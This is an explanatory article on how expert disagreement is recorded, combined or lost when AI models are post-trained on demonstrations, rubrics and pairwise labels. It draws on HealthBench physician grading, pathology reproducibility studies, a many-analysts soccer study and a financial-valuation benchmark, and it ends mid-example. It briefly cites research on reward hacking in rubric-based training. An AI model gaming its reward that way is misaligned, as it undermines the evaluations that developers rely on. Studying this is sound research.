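# Expert disagreement in AI training data: demonstrations, rubrics and pairwise labels

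## Where qualified experts differ, and what each training format records

To teach language models professional judgment, developers use professionals' finished work, scoring criteria, and verdicts on which of two answers is better. The professionals often disagree. Two cardiologists may recommend different treatments, or two litigators different strategies, and in many cases neither has made a mistake. A contested case is a question on which qualified experts, given the same information, reach different defensible answers.

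Suppose ten specialists see the same patient. Six favour plan A, an operation that cures more patients but injures some. Four favour plan B, a course of drugs that is safer but less likely to cure. Each specialist can defend their choice. Anyone who asked all ten would learn that they disagree, roughly how they split, and why. A model trained on their judgment may learn much less, depending partly on the form in which developers collect that judgment.

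### How a model learns from expert work

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Together these probabilities determine how likely the model is to produce any given answer. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers first train the model on a vast body of general text. In a later phase, called post-training, they draw on demonstrations, rubrics and pairwise labels to adjust the policy for use.

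The most direct format is the demonstration, a complete piece of work by an expert that the model learns to imitate. One specialist writes up the patient's case in full and ends with a recommendation. In supervised fine-tuning, also called behaviour cloning, the developer feeds in the patient's details and adjusts the model's parameters to make the specialist's text more probable, token by token. Training minimises the negative log probability that the model gives the specialist's answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when a prompt has a single target answer, this loss is lowest when the model gives that answer probability one. If the specialist favoured the operation, a model that imitates perfectly recommends the operation every time, and the data don't record plan B unless the specialist mentioned it.

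If the developer collected ten demonstrations instead, six for plan A and four for plan B, the same loss would be −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of plan A. This loss is lowest at p = 0.6. So the minority plan disappears because the developer collected only one demonstration, not because the model learns by imitation. Real models do not reach the minimum exactly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that their answers can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring the variety closer to the target in both cases.

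The other two formats work on whole answers. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that fine-tuning on examples raises the probability of particular text, while preference training shows the model what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid.

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with point weights, that a person or model uses to score an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such scores. Each prompt had its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, a second language model judged whether an answer met each criterion, and the score was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. The model being trained wrote sixteen answers to each prompt,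 and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the formula in which faults have negative weights, and an answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight.

For the patient above, a specialist who favours the operation might write three criteria: the answer recommends plan A (1.0), it explains the main risk of the plan it recommends (0.7), and it mentions the alternative (0.3). A thorough answer for plan A scores 2.0 out of 2.0, while an equally thorough answer for plan B scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5. A colleague who favours plan B would give the first point to that plan instead. A third author might give the point to either plan if the answer includes reasons, and both answers would then get full marks. A rubric can therefore record the disagreement, but only if its author writes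 it in. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics from reference answers, and a rubric built that way presumably starts from the position in the reference answer.

The third format, the pairwise label, records which of two answers a judge preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 screened contractors, who were not specialists in medicine or law, first wrote demonstrations for fine-tuning. They then ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other (the Bradley-Terry model). The developers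 then trained the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

When the ten specialists compare one good answer for plan A with one for plan B, six prefer the answer for plan A. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard next step, which is to keep the majority label, meaning the most common verdict. The label is then A, the same as if all ten had preferred A.

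Gunjal and colleagues compared training formats on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. A small model scored 20.4% when fine-tuned on expert answers and 34.8% when trained on human-written rubrics. HealthBench is scored with rubrics, which probably favours the rubric-trained model, and an average over a thousand prompts doesn't show how either model did on the prompts where experts disagree.

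### The verdict depends on who was asked

Developers seldom ask ten specialists. Suppose 60% of the profession favours plan A and 40% favours plan B, and a developer records the majority verdict of three members chosen at random. All three favour A with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The developer therefore records A for 64.8% of such panels and B for the other 35.2%, even though the patient and the profession are the same. The chance of recording A rises slowly with panel size, to 68.3% with five members and 84.6% with twenty-five.

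Panels of three are also unanimous in 28% of draws, and nearly a quarter of those unanimous panels favour plan B. A developer who saw only one such panel would think the case was settled.

In real labeling projects, the labels also depend on who gives them, though to varying degrees. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The labelers they hired matched them on only 38% of the sentiment items and 46% of the summaries, where guessing would give 25%. Ouyang and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a group left out of training with 69.6%. Changing the group may therefore matter little for everyday requests. It should matter most for questions that split a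 profession, because replacing one panel member can change the verdict.

### Three points at which disagreement can vanish

Disagreement can first be lost during data collection. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to limit costs, and told labelers to skip very unclear requests. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) observe in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference datasets carry either one annotator's label or a single consensus label. When a dataset has only a consensus label, someone may still have the individual votes, but no one can recover the opinion of a second specialist who was never consulted.

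Even when the collected labels record disagreement, it can be lost when developers combine them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes the common procedures. Developers take the majority label, have annotators discuss the item or hand it to a tie-breaker (adjudication), or drop items with low agreement. For the ten specialists, the majority rule yields A, and adjudication yields whatever the discussion or the tie-breaker settles on. Dropping the item leaves the model with no guidance on the kind of patient specialists disagree about. The original release of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, left out samples with high disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues put them back, annotators diverged on 24% of all pairs. In a second dataset, MultiPref, annotators diverged on 39%.

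A fair argument for combining experts' judgments is that the patient will get one treatment, so somebody has to choose. Xu and colleagues answer that a single decision can still leave the disagreement on record, as when courts issue one binding ruling by majority and publish the dissent.

Disagreement can also be lost at the third point, training and use, even if every vote is in the data. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculated how the standard training method changes a split in preferences. If a reward model has learned the 60/40 shares perfectly, it scores plan A higher than plan B by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. In the best policy under the training objective, the odds of A over B equal the starting odds multiplied by (0.6/0.4) to the power 1/β, where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from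 the starting model. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began with even odds would then recommend plan A 98.3% of the time, and one that began at nine to one for plan B would recommend plan A about 86% of the time. In the paper's own example, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999%.

Actual training may not reach the optimum these figures describe, but actual reward models seem to exaggerate the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. Slocum and colleagues propose controlling the variety of answers separately from the pull toward the starting model. In theory this restores the 60/40 shares, but in practice they got the best results from a setting between the standard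 recipe and full proportionality. They also give the main argument for leaving some of the amplification in place, which is that if the four dissenting votes were slips, pushing the policy toward the majority corrects for them, much as a majority vote does.

Amplification can affect a model's ability to argue the other side as well as its default answer. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, in everyday decisions where each of two reasonable options expressed one side. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which option expressed it. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability. The study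 used cultural values rather than treatment plans, and its training signal was deliberately one-sided. If the result carries over, a doctor who asks such a model for the best case for plan B could get a poor one.

A user who asks once gets a single plan, even from a policy that keeps the 60/40 shares. If the policy is set to take the most probable token at every step, as is common in testing, it will tend to give everyone plan A. Developers can raise the sampling temperature, which makes the next-token probabilities more even, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work showing that this cannot recover variety lost in training. Slocum and colleagues found that text quality fell quickly at temperatures above 1.

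### Error, noise and differences of value

Whether any of these losses is bad depends on why the four specialists dissented. An error is a judgment based on a mistake, such as a misread chart or a misunderstood instruction. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, including one expert's variation from day to day. A value difference means that experts agree on the facts and probabilities but weigh outcomes differently, as when two surgeons accept the same cure and complication rates but rank the plans differently. Specialists may also read thin evidence differently and estimate different odds of a cure, and nobody can yet say who is right.

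Noise, error and differences in values can all produce the same six-to-four tally. A majority vote is a sensible way to handle noise, and also error if most of the judges are right. But when judges differ in their values, the vote makes the majority's priorities look like fact.

Not every split between experts reflects a difference in principle. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding a stable view, or form one on the spot from the wording. When they removed the least consistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their main remedy is to ask the same person again, later or in different words. If a specialist picks plan A on Monday and plan B on Thursday, those choices don't reveal a value. But repetition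 doesn't detect stable differences in how people interpret the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and a colleague who always takes it to mean "supportive" will both look consistent, even though they disagree because they are answering different questions.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which judges give the same verdict. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases, and that physicians grading HealthBench answers disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

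Raw agreement overstates how well judges agree when one verdict is much more common than the others, because they would often match by chance. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, is observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus expected agreement. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort rubric criteria into factual, procedural and normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but most criteria fell into the normative class, so chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. For comparison, psychiatrists in field trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, reached a kappa of 0.28 for major depression.

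Kraus and Kroll advise against relying on percent agreement. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two judges, Fleiss' kappa for more than two judges who all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when not every judge sees every item. Correcting for chance agreement matters when comparing studies. The InstructGPT labelers' raw agreement of 72.6% looks far better than the kappa of 0.268 that Zhang and colleagues report for MultiPref, but if chance agreement on a two-way choice is 50%, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.45.

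No version of the statistic identifies the cause of a disagreement. If specialists split 60/40 for plan A on every patient in a set, two specialists drawn at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The overall shares of A and B predict the same 52% by chance, so kappa is zero, even if every specialist would give the same answer next month for the same well-argued reasons. A high value doesn't guarantee sound labels either. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers whose rules for classifying television programmes by violence were so tight that coders agreed very well, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

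## Physicians grading the same answers: separating error, noise and differences of value

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench to look for causes of disagreement that an agreement statistic can't show. HealthBench's published data include 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation, a model's reply and a single criterion, and marked the criterion as met or not met. The data contain 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion, which Borgohain and Mariathas call cases, based on 34 criteria. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgments and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

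The graders agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Two graders who each marked "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on 64.6% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The resulting kappa is about 0.36.

### How the variation divides

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgment as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and fitted a linear mixed model, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources:

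judgment = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect is a grader's general leniency or strictness. The criterion effect is how easy a criterion is to satisfy, whoever grades. Everything else goes into the residual. Of the total variance of 0.181, physicians accounted for 0.004 (2.4%), criteria for 0.029 (15.8%) and the residual for 0.148 (81.8%).

The physicians hardly differed in overall strictness. Excluding seven outlying graders' votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being graded had more effect, but mainly on whether a reply passed. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement instead of the marks, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation.

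Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% residual as disagreement, but it also includes differences between the replies themselves, because their model has no term for the quality of the individual reply. Suppose one reply clearly tells a patient to call an ambulance and another clearly fails to. Even if two physicians agree about both, the difference between the replies ends up in the residual.

The paper's own figures allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases. With marks of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. Subtracting 0.004 for differences in general strictness leaves about 0.106 for disagreement over particular cases. The remaining 0.042 of the residual, more than a quarter, comes from differences between replies that the graders saw the same way. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest component, but it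 makes up a little under 60% of the total variance, not 82%.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named these components in their book *Noise*. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, applied the names to 14 studies of doctors' decisions. System noise is all the variation among professionals who judge the same case. Level noise is the part that comes from differences in their average judgments, as when one grader is stricter overall than another. Pattern noise is what remains, the variation in how a particular judge responds to particular cases. Some pattern noise is stable, as when a physician is lenient about most things but always strict about drug doses. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing conditions such as fatigue or a rushed clinic.

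In HealthBench, the physician share of 2.4% is level noise. The criterion share isn't noise, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The residual combines stable pattern noise, occasion noise and the differences between replies that physicians agree on.

There is one hint of stable differences between physicians. Adding a term for each pairing of physician and criterion halved the share of variation attributed to the criterion and left the residual unchanged. The other half probably went to the new term, which would mean that about 8% of the variation comes from physicians who are consistently stricter or more lenient about particular criteria.

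Calling a physician's habit "noise" assumes that it doesn't reflect a difference of values. One of the studies that Dlugos and colleagues classify as noise found that physicians over 56 gave more weight to infection-related side effects than younger colleagues did. In another, some critical-care physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the prognosis. These differences may be mere habits or may reflect considered views about which harms matter most, but a variance model would treat both the same way.

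### Predicting which cases will split experts

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases would divide the graders, measuring success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Simple features such as the length of the reply gave 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text gave 0.485. None of 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a reliable difference in disagreement.

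In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) had more success with photographs of the retina. Doctors had graded each photograph from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. On more than 20% of the photographs, some doctors gave a grade that meant referring the patient to a specialist and others gave one that did not.

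Raghu and colleagues prove that the obvious way to forecast doctors' disagreement, training a model to predict their grades and using its uncertainty, is biased when the doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients have photographs that look alike, and the doctors, who have also read the patients' histories, all give the first group grade 2 and the second group grade 3. A model given only the photographs will predict an even split between the grades for each patient, which looks like strong disagreement even though the doctors agreed about every patient.

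They therefore trained a second kind of model to predict disagreement directly. They measured each photograph's disagreement as one minus the sum of the squared shares of each grade, which is the chance that two grades drawn at random differ. A 60/40 split gives 0.48. In the example above every photograph gets zero, so the model learns to predict zero. The direct method reached an AUC of 0.781, slightly above the 0.766 of the best version of the indirect method. It also did better in every comparison on a separate set of photographs for which specialists had discussed their grades and reached a consensus. It ranked those photographs by how far individual grades strayed from the consensus, and its ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades.

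If a model can predict disagreement from an image, the disagreement isn't spread randomly over patients, but its cause is still unclear. A photograph may divide doctors because it is hard to read, or because the disease lies close to the boundary between two grades. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs, one that every doctor graded 1 (no disease) and one whose grades were widely spread. After discussion, the doctors gave both a 1, so at least some of the spread on the second was probably error.

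### Why missing information divided physicians and medical ambiguity did not

The most surprising result in the HealthBench analysis is that graders split about twice as often when more information could reduce the uncertainty as when the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity. Physicians had separately agreed on labels for the type of uncertainty in 711 of the conversations, which cover 8,526 cases. Graders split on 28.0% of cases labeled as having reducible uncertainty, where the user left out context or phrased something ambiguously. They split on 13.4% of cases labeled as having only medical ambiguity, and on 13.2% of those labeled as having no uncertainty.

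This seems the wrong way round, because one would expect physicians to disagree about clearly ambiguous cases, such as a patient for whom six specialists would operate and four would prescribe drugs. Chance doesn't explain the result. At the top of the confidence interval, the odds of disagreement in the ambiguous group are 25% higher than in the group with no uncertainty, which would bring the ambiguous group's rate to about 16%, still far below 28%.

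One possible reading is that the graders were judging a reply, not choosing a treatment. When the evidence is unsettled, a good reply acknowledges that, and a physician who would operate can agree with one who wouldn't that it did. Replies are harder to grade this way when information is missing, because one physician may accept a reply that covers several possibilities, while another wants the model to ask a question first.

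The published rates fit this reading. The three groups' combined disagreement rate is 19.2%, the same rate that Borgohain and Mariathas report for HealthBench's "hedging" cluster, so the comparison probably covered only cases about how a reply should handle uncertainty. That rate was the lowest of the seven clusters, and the cluster about seeking context had the highest, 30.0%. But these rates don't show what the graders themselves would have prescribed. Asking the same physicians for their own treatment choice alongside the grade would test the reading. If it is right, they should disagree on the treatment but agree on the grade.

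The labels could also have produced the result. Physicians assigned them by consensus, so a conversation counted as medically ambiguous only if physicians agreed that it was. A question that some physicians consider open and others consider settled may be more divisive, but it may never have received that label. Conversations with both missing information and real ambiguity went into the reducible-uncertainty group, because that label applies whenever any of the uncertainty is reducible.

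A third possibility is that the replies to ambiguous questions were easier to grade. Graders split much more often on borderline replies than on clearly good or bad ones. If most replies to ambiguous questions clearly passed or failed, graders would seldom disagree about them, even where the medical question was unsettled. Comparing the groups at equal pass rates would test this.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling information gaps could reduce disagreement in medical evaluations. This seems like good advice for writing test conversations, though the labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation. Nobody asked the physicians about treatment when the evidence is ambiguous, so the results don't show that they agree about it.

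### Experts who judge the same case twice

The data are also limited because exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. Most disagreements are therefore one against one, which doesn't show whether physicians at large would split 80/20 or 50/50. The analysis had also not been peer reviewed when the paper appeared as a preprint.

Most importantly, no physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell a physician's settled view from a passing mood. If HealthBench physicians had graded cases twice and reversed themselves on 10% of them, half of that rate, 0.05, would be occasion noise. The remaining 0.06 of the 0.11 variance within cases would come from stable differences between physicians.

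Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar test in which 49 pathologists read 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. For invasive cancer, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time and agreed with each other on 89% of readings. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, those figures fell to 53% and 43%. So on the borderline slides, a pathologist differed from a colleague 57% of the time and from their own earlier reading 47% of the time. Most of the apparent disagreement between experts on these slides would have appeared even if a single pathologist had read them twice.

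Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20–40% of the HealthBench residual. If the graders were as inconsistent with their own earlier judgments as pathologists reading atypia, the share would be around 60%. But grading written advice is a different task from examining cells, and nobody knows whether that figure applies to it.

Diagnoses from skin biopsies are similarly unreliable in the middle of the range. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) studied how pathologists from ten US states read 240 biopsies. According to *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, which uses the same data, each pathologist read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart. Vogt, in *Certain melanomas are often misdiagnosed*, quotes the conclusion that diagnoses from moderately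 abnormal moles to early invasive melanoma were "neither reproducible nor accurate".

Experts can be far more consistent on a narrower task. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on a course in which 751 pathologists learned to score a protein that helps doctors choose a cancer drug. They judged whether each sample passed a cutoff. Each pathologist's two readings matched 95.9% of the time at one cutoff and 91.4% at the other. But they had just been trained, and the second reading came on the second day of the course, so some may have remembered their answers.

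Physicians can also change their own treatment decisions. Dlugos and colleagues describe a 1982 survey that asked surgeons about the same patients at different times. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the responses reversed. Agreement among the surgeons exceeded 90% in only five of the 19 cases. If a training set recorded each surgeon only once, many of these unstable answers would look like firm professional judgments.

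### Later outcomes as a check for error

An expert can be consistently wrong. Showing this requires evidence other than another expert's opinion, such as whether a throat culture grows streptococci.

A panel verdict can't reliably show which physicians were wrong, because it counts a dissenter as wrong even when the dissenter was right. Researchers often use one as the truth anyway. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) used the majority diagnosis of eight pathologists or, where there was no majority, the diagnosis of the most experienced.

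One outcome is weak evidence about whether a doctor's risk estimate was right, because a patient with a 15% risk of having a disease does sometimes have it. But if a doctor puts 200 patients at 15%, about 30 of them should have the disease, give or take ten. If 60 do, the doctor is underestimating the risk. This check often fails for a choice between two treatments because, as Dlugos and colleagues point out, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment.

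Two findings can have the same agreement score for different reasons. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, radiologists looked for six findings on 1,100 chest X-rays. Their agreement on fractures and on enlarged hearts was the same, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51. The researchers attributed the disagreement on fractures mainly to readers overlooking them, which is error, and the disagreement on enlarged hearts to readers using different thresholds for what counts as abnormal.

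When the true diagnoses are known, signal detection analysis can separate these two components by estimating how well a person tells diseased from healthy cases and, separately, how readily they call a case diseased. Both can affect the same person's verdict. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, two of six examiners were worse at telling malignant tumours from benign ones and also more inclined to call a tumour malignant.

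### Treatment thresholds and values

The threshold model, which *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* traces to Pauker and Kassirer, gives a way to isolate differences in values. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a patient has a disease. Treatment brings a benefit B if the patient has it and does harm H if not. If the probability of disease is p, treating is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H / (B + H). That fraction is the doctor's treatment threshold. *How do physicians decide to treat* explains that a doctor treats above the threshold, withholds treatment below it, and is indifferent at it.

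Two doctors can both put a patient's risk at 15% and still disagree about whether to treat. The first treats above 10%, which means she counts the benefit as nine times the harm, so she treats this patient because 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 is more than 0.85. The second treats above 20%, which means he counts the benefit as four times the harm, so he doesn't treat because 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 is less than 0.85. If they also agree on how often the treatment works and how often it injures patients, they differ only in values.

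A third doctor shares the second doctor's threshold of 20% but puts the risk at 25%, so she treats. Counting votes would group her with the first doctor, although she has the second doctor's values and disagrees with him about a fact. More information can also end a disagreement without changing anyone's values. If a test moves the agreed risk to 25%, the first two doctors both treat, and if it moves the risk to 5%, neither does. This may partly explain why missing information divided the HealthBench graders, since different thresholds are more likely to lead to different decisions when a case is incomplete.

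Thresholds vary widely with what is at stake. In examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria even when it is fairly unlikely, but doctors want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *The threshold model revisited* argues that thresholds probably also differ between doctors, and that this may explain part of the large variation in medical practice.

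Researchers can sometimes infer a physician's threshold from ordinary labels. In *Deciphering the Morphology of Motor Evoked Potentials*, five neurologists classified recordings of muscle responses as normal or abnormal. The researchers fitted a separate model to each neurologist's labels and found that a single measure of the signal's irregularity predicted all five sets of labels well. The neurologists were looking at the same feature and differed mostly in their cutoffs. But the researchers describe the choice of cutoff in this task as rather arbitrary, so different thresholds do not always reflect different values. To find out whether they do, researchers have to ask the doctors how much they think a missed case and a needless treatment would each harm the patient, and ask again a few months later.

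## Research and financial analyses as demonstrations: learning from experts who take different routes

A researcher analysing a dataset or an analyst valuing a company makes dozens of decisions, each depending on the ones before it, while a physician marking a criterion as met makes one. A finished analysis used as a demonstration shows a model only the route that one expert took.

### Twenty-nine analyses of one dataset

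Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Each team first worked alone. The teams then reviewed one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own.

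Their methods ranged from simple linear regression to Bayesian clustering. They also chose different covariates, the other characteristics an analysis adjusts for, such as a player's height or position. All 29 teams adjusted for the number of games played, but beyond that they used 21 different sets of covariates. Three teams adjusted for nothing else.

The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for a player with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found statistically significantly higher odds for players with darker skin, and nine found no significant effect in either direction.

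The range makes the teams look further apart than most of them were. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lie between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest has a confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66, so wide that it excludes almost no plausible value. Some teams also reached different verdicts from the same estimate. Two teams estimated 1.28, but one had an interval of 1.04 to 1.57 and called the effect significant, while the other had an interval of 0.77 to 2.13 and did not.

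Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor the ratings they gave one another's methods readily explained the spread in their results. A developer who kept only the best-rated analyses would therefore still have had conflicting results.

Some of the spread may have been due to error. Ten teams had adjusted for a player's club or league, although players change clubs and the data gave only their club and league at the time of collection. After a debate about whether this was defensible, the organisers asked those teams to rerun their models without the two variables and let them choose which version to keep. The question was also imprecise. A team that adjusts for nothing is testing whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, while one that adjusts for position is testing whether they get more than light-skinned players in the same position. Both are fair readings, and a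 more exact question would probably have brought the teams' results closer together.

If a developer picked one of the 29 reports at random as a demonstration, the model would learn from a report without a significant effect 31% of the time. If two developers picked different reports at random, only one of the two reports would have a significant effect 44% of the time. The model would also learn to be as confident as the team it imitated. One team reported an odds ratio of 1.02 with an interval of 1.00 to 1.03, and another reported 1.71 with an interval of 1.70 to 1.72. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after the team has chosen a method. A model that imitated either report would learn to give a very precise estimate without indicating that a competent colleague would have given a different one.

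### Grading analysts against other analysts

Company valuations differ at least as much. An analyst projects a company's accounts several years ahead, then converts the forecast cash into a value per share using a discount rate, a yearly percentage that reflects risk. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,001 valuation spreadsheets that practising analysts had built for commercial work. For 65 companies, the researchers had two or three spreadsheets by different analysts. They treated one as the answer key, graded another against it, then swapped the two.

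Lu and colleagues compared up to nine quantities. A revenue forecast passed if it was within 5% of the key, a share price if it was within 10%, and a discount rate if it was within half a percentage point. The median professional matched the key on a third of the quantities. The score was below 0.70 in 92.6% of comparisons, and a third of scores stayed below that level when every tolerance was four times as wide. The median was the same for models built from the same year's accounts, so the analysts' use of accounts from different years doesn't explain the disagreement. Fourteen of the same-year comparisons included a share price, and in none of them did the prices agree within 10%.

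Analysts agreed most often on the risk-free interest rate (66% of comparisons), which they can largely read off the market, and least often on the discount rate (13%), which combines several judgments. Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement falls as judgment plays a larger part. The general pattern is believable, but the exact order depends on the tolerances. Next year's revenue ranked second for agreement at the standard tolerances but fifth when they were tripled. The comparison also can't show which analyst was right, so it counts both mistakes and defensible differences as disagreement.

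### A standard drawn from professional practice

Lu and colleagues used the spreadsheets to build GAUGE, a test in which an AI agent constructs a full financial model from three years of accounts. The test has 56 criteria. Code checks whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the historical figures match the source. A language model judges qualities such as whether the revenue forecast is based on real economic drivers. For a few quantities that depend on judgment, GAUGE compares the agent's number with reference values, mostly ranges taken from professional practice.

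The discount rate is one example of how GAUGE sets a range. Suppose the analyst who originally valued the company used 9%. GAUGE allows 3.74 percentage points either side, because nine in ten pairs of analysts differed by no more than that. It then narrows the range to the middle 80% of rates used in the industry, say 7% to 11%. A rate inside this range earns 100 points, a rate just outside it, here between 5% and 13%, earns 60, and any other rate earns zero. A second analyst who chose 10.5% would fail against the first analyst's figure under the half-point rule, but gets full marks under GAUGE.

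GAUGE marks each criterion as active, optional or not applicable for each of 25 industry groups. A model of a machinery maker must allow for the business cycle, so an agent can't just extend profit margins from a boom year. If the company also lends money to its customers, a separate model of the lending arm earns points, but leaving it out isn't penalized. For a bank, the usual discount rate doesn't apply, because borrowing is part of its ordinary business, and under GAUGE the valuation should be based on dividends or similar measures.

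Eight faults count as defects whatever the analyst's views, and each caps the total score. They include a balance sheet that doesn't balance, forecasts typed in as fixed numbers instead of formulas, and using information from after the valuation date. One spreadsheet passed 96% of its criteria, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. An average of the criteria would have given it 60, and the cap reduced that to 40.

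When Lu and colleagues tested the ranges on companies left out of the calibration, 82.4% of professional discount rates fell inside the industry range, whereas only 13% of comparisons with a single colleague's rate had matched. A wide enough range would include any value, so they also shifted the professionals' figures by twice the typical disagreement between analysts. Of these altered values, 66.1% fell outside the industry ranges, but about a third still passed.

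Scores on the full test also rose with experience. Twelve senior analysts averaged 88.3, eighteen junior analysts 66.0 and twenty-five finance students 43.2. The best of 24 AI agents, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4, although it had at most 30 minutes per task, while the senior analysts typically took more than three hours.

GAUGE still relies partly on a single analyst. The range for the discount rate is centred on one analyst's choice, and the forecast profit margin earns full marks only if it is close to one hidden reference figure. The numerical checks also don't assess explanations, so an unusual discount rate falls outside the range even if the reasons for it are excellent, and a typical one falls inside it even if no reasons are given. Other criteria do assess parts of the reasoning.

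Experts agreed much more when grading work than when producing it. In a check of the language-model judge, three experts applied GAUGE's written criteria to 460 cases and agreed 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The HealthBench results raised the possibility that physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree on whether an answer is good. These figures fit that idea, though they come from different people doing different tasks.

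### How imitation produces a route nobody took

GAUGE can give full marks to several different analyses. Teaching a model to produce several from demonstrations is a separate problem. Robotics researchers encountered it early because a robot's action is often a number, and a model can average the numbers from different demonstrations.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle. Six of ten expert drivers steer left, recorded as −1, and four steer right, recorded as +1. A common form of behaviour cloning trains the model to output the steering value x with the lowest average squared error:

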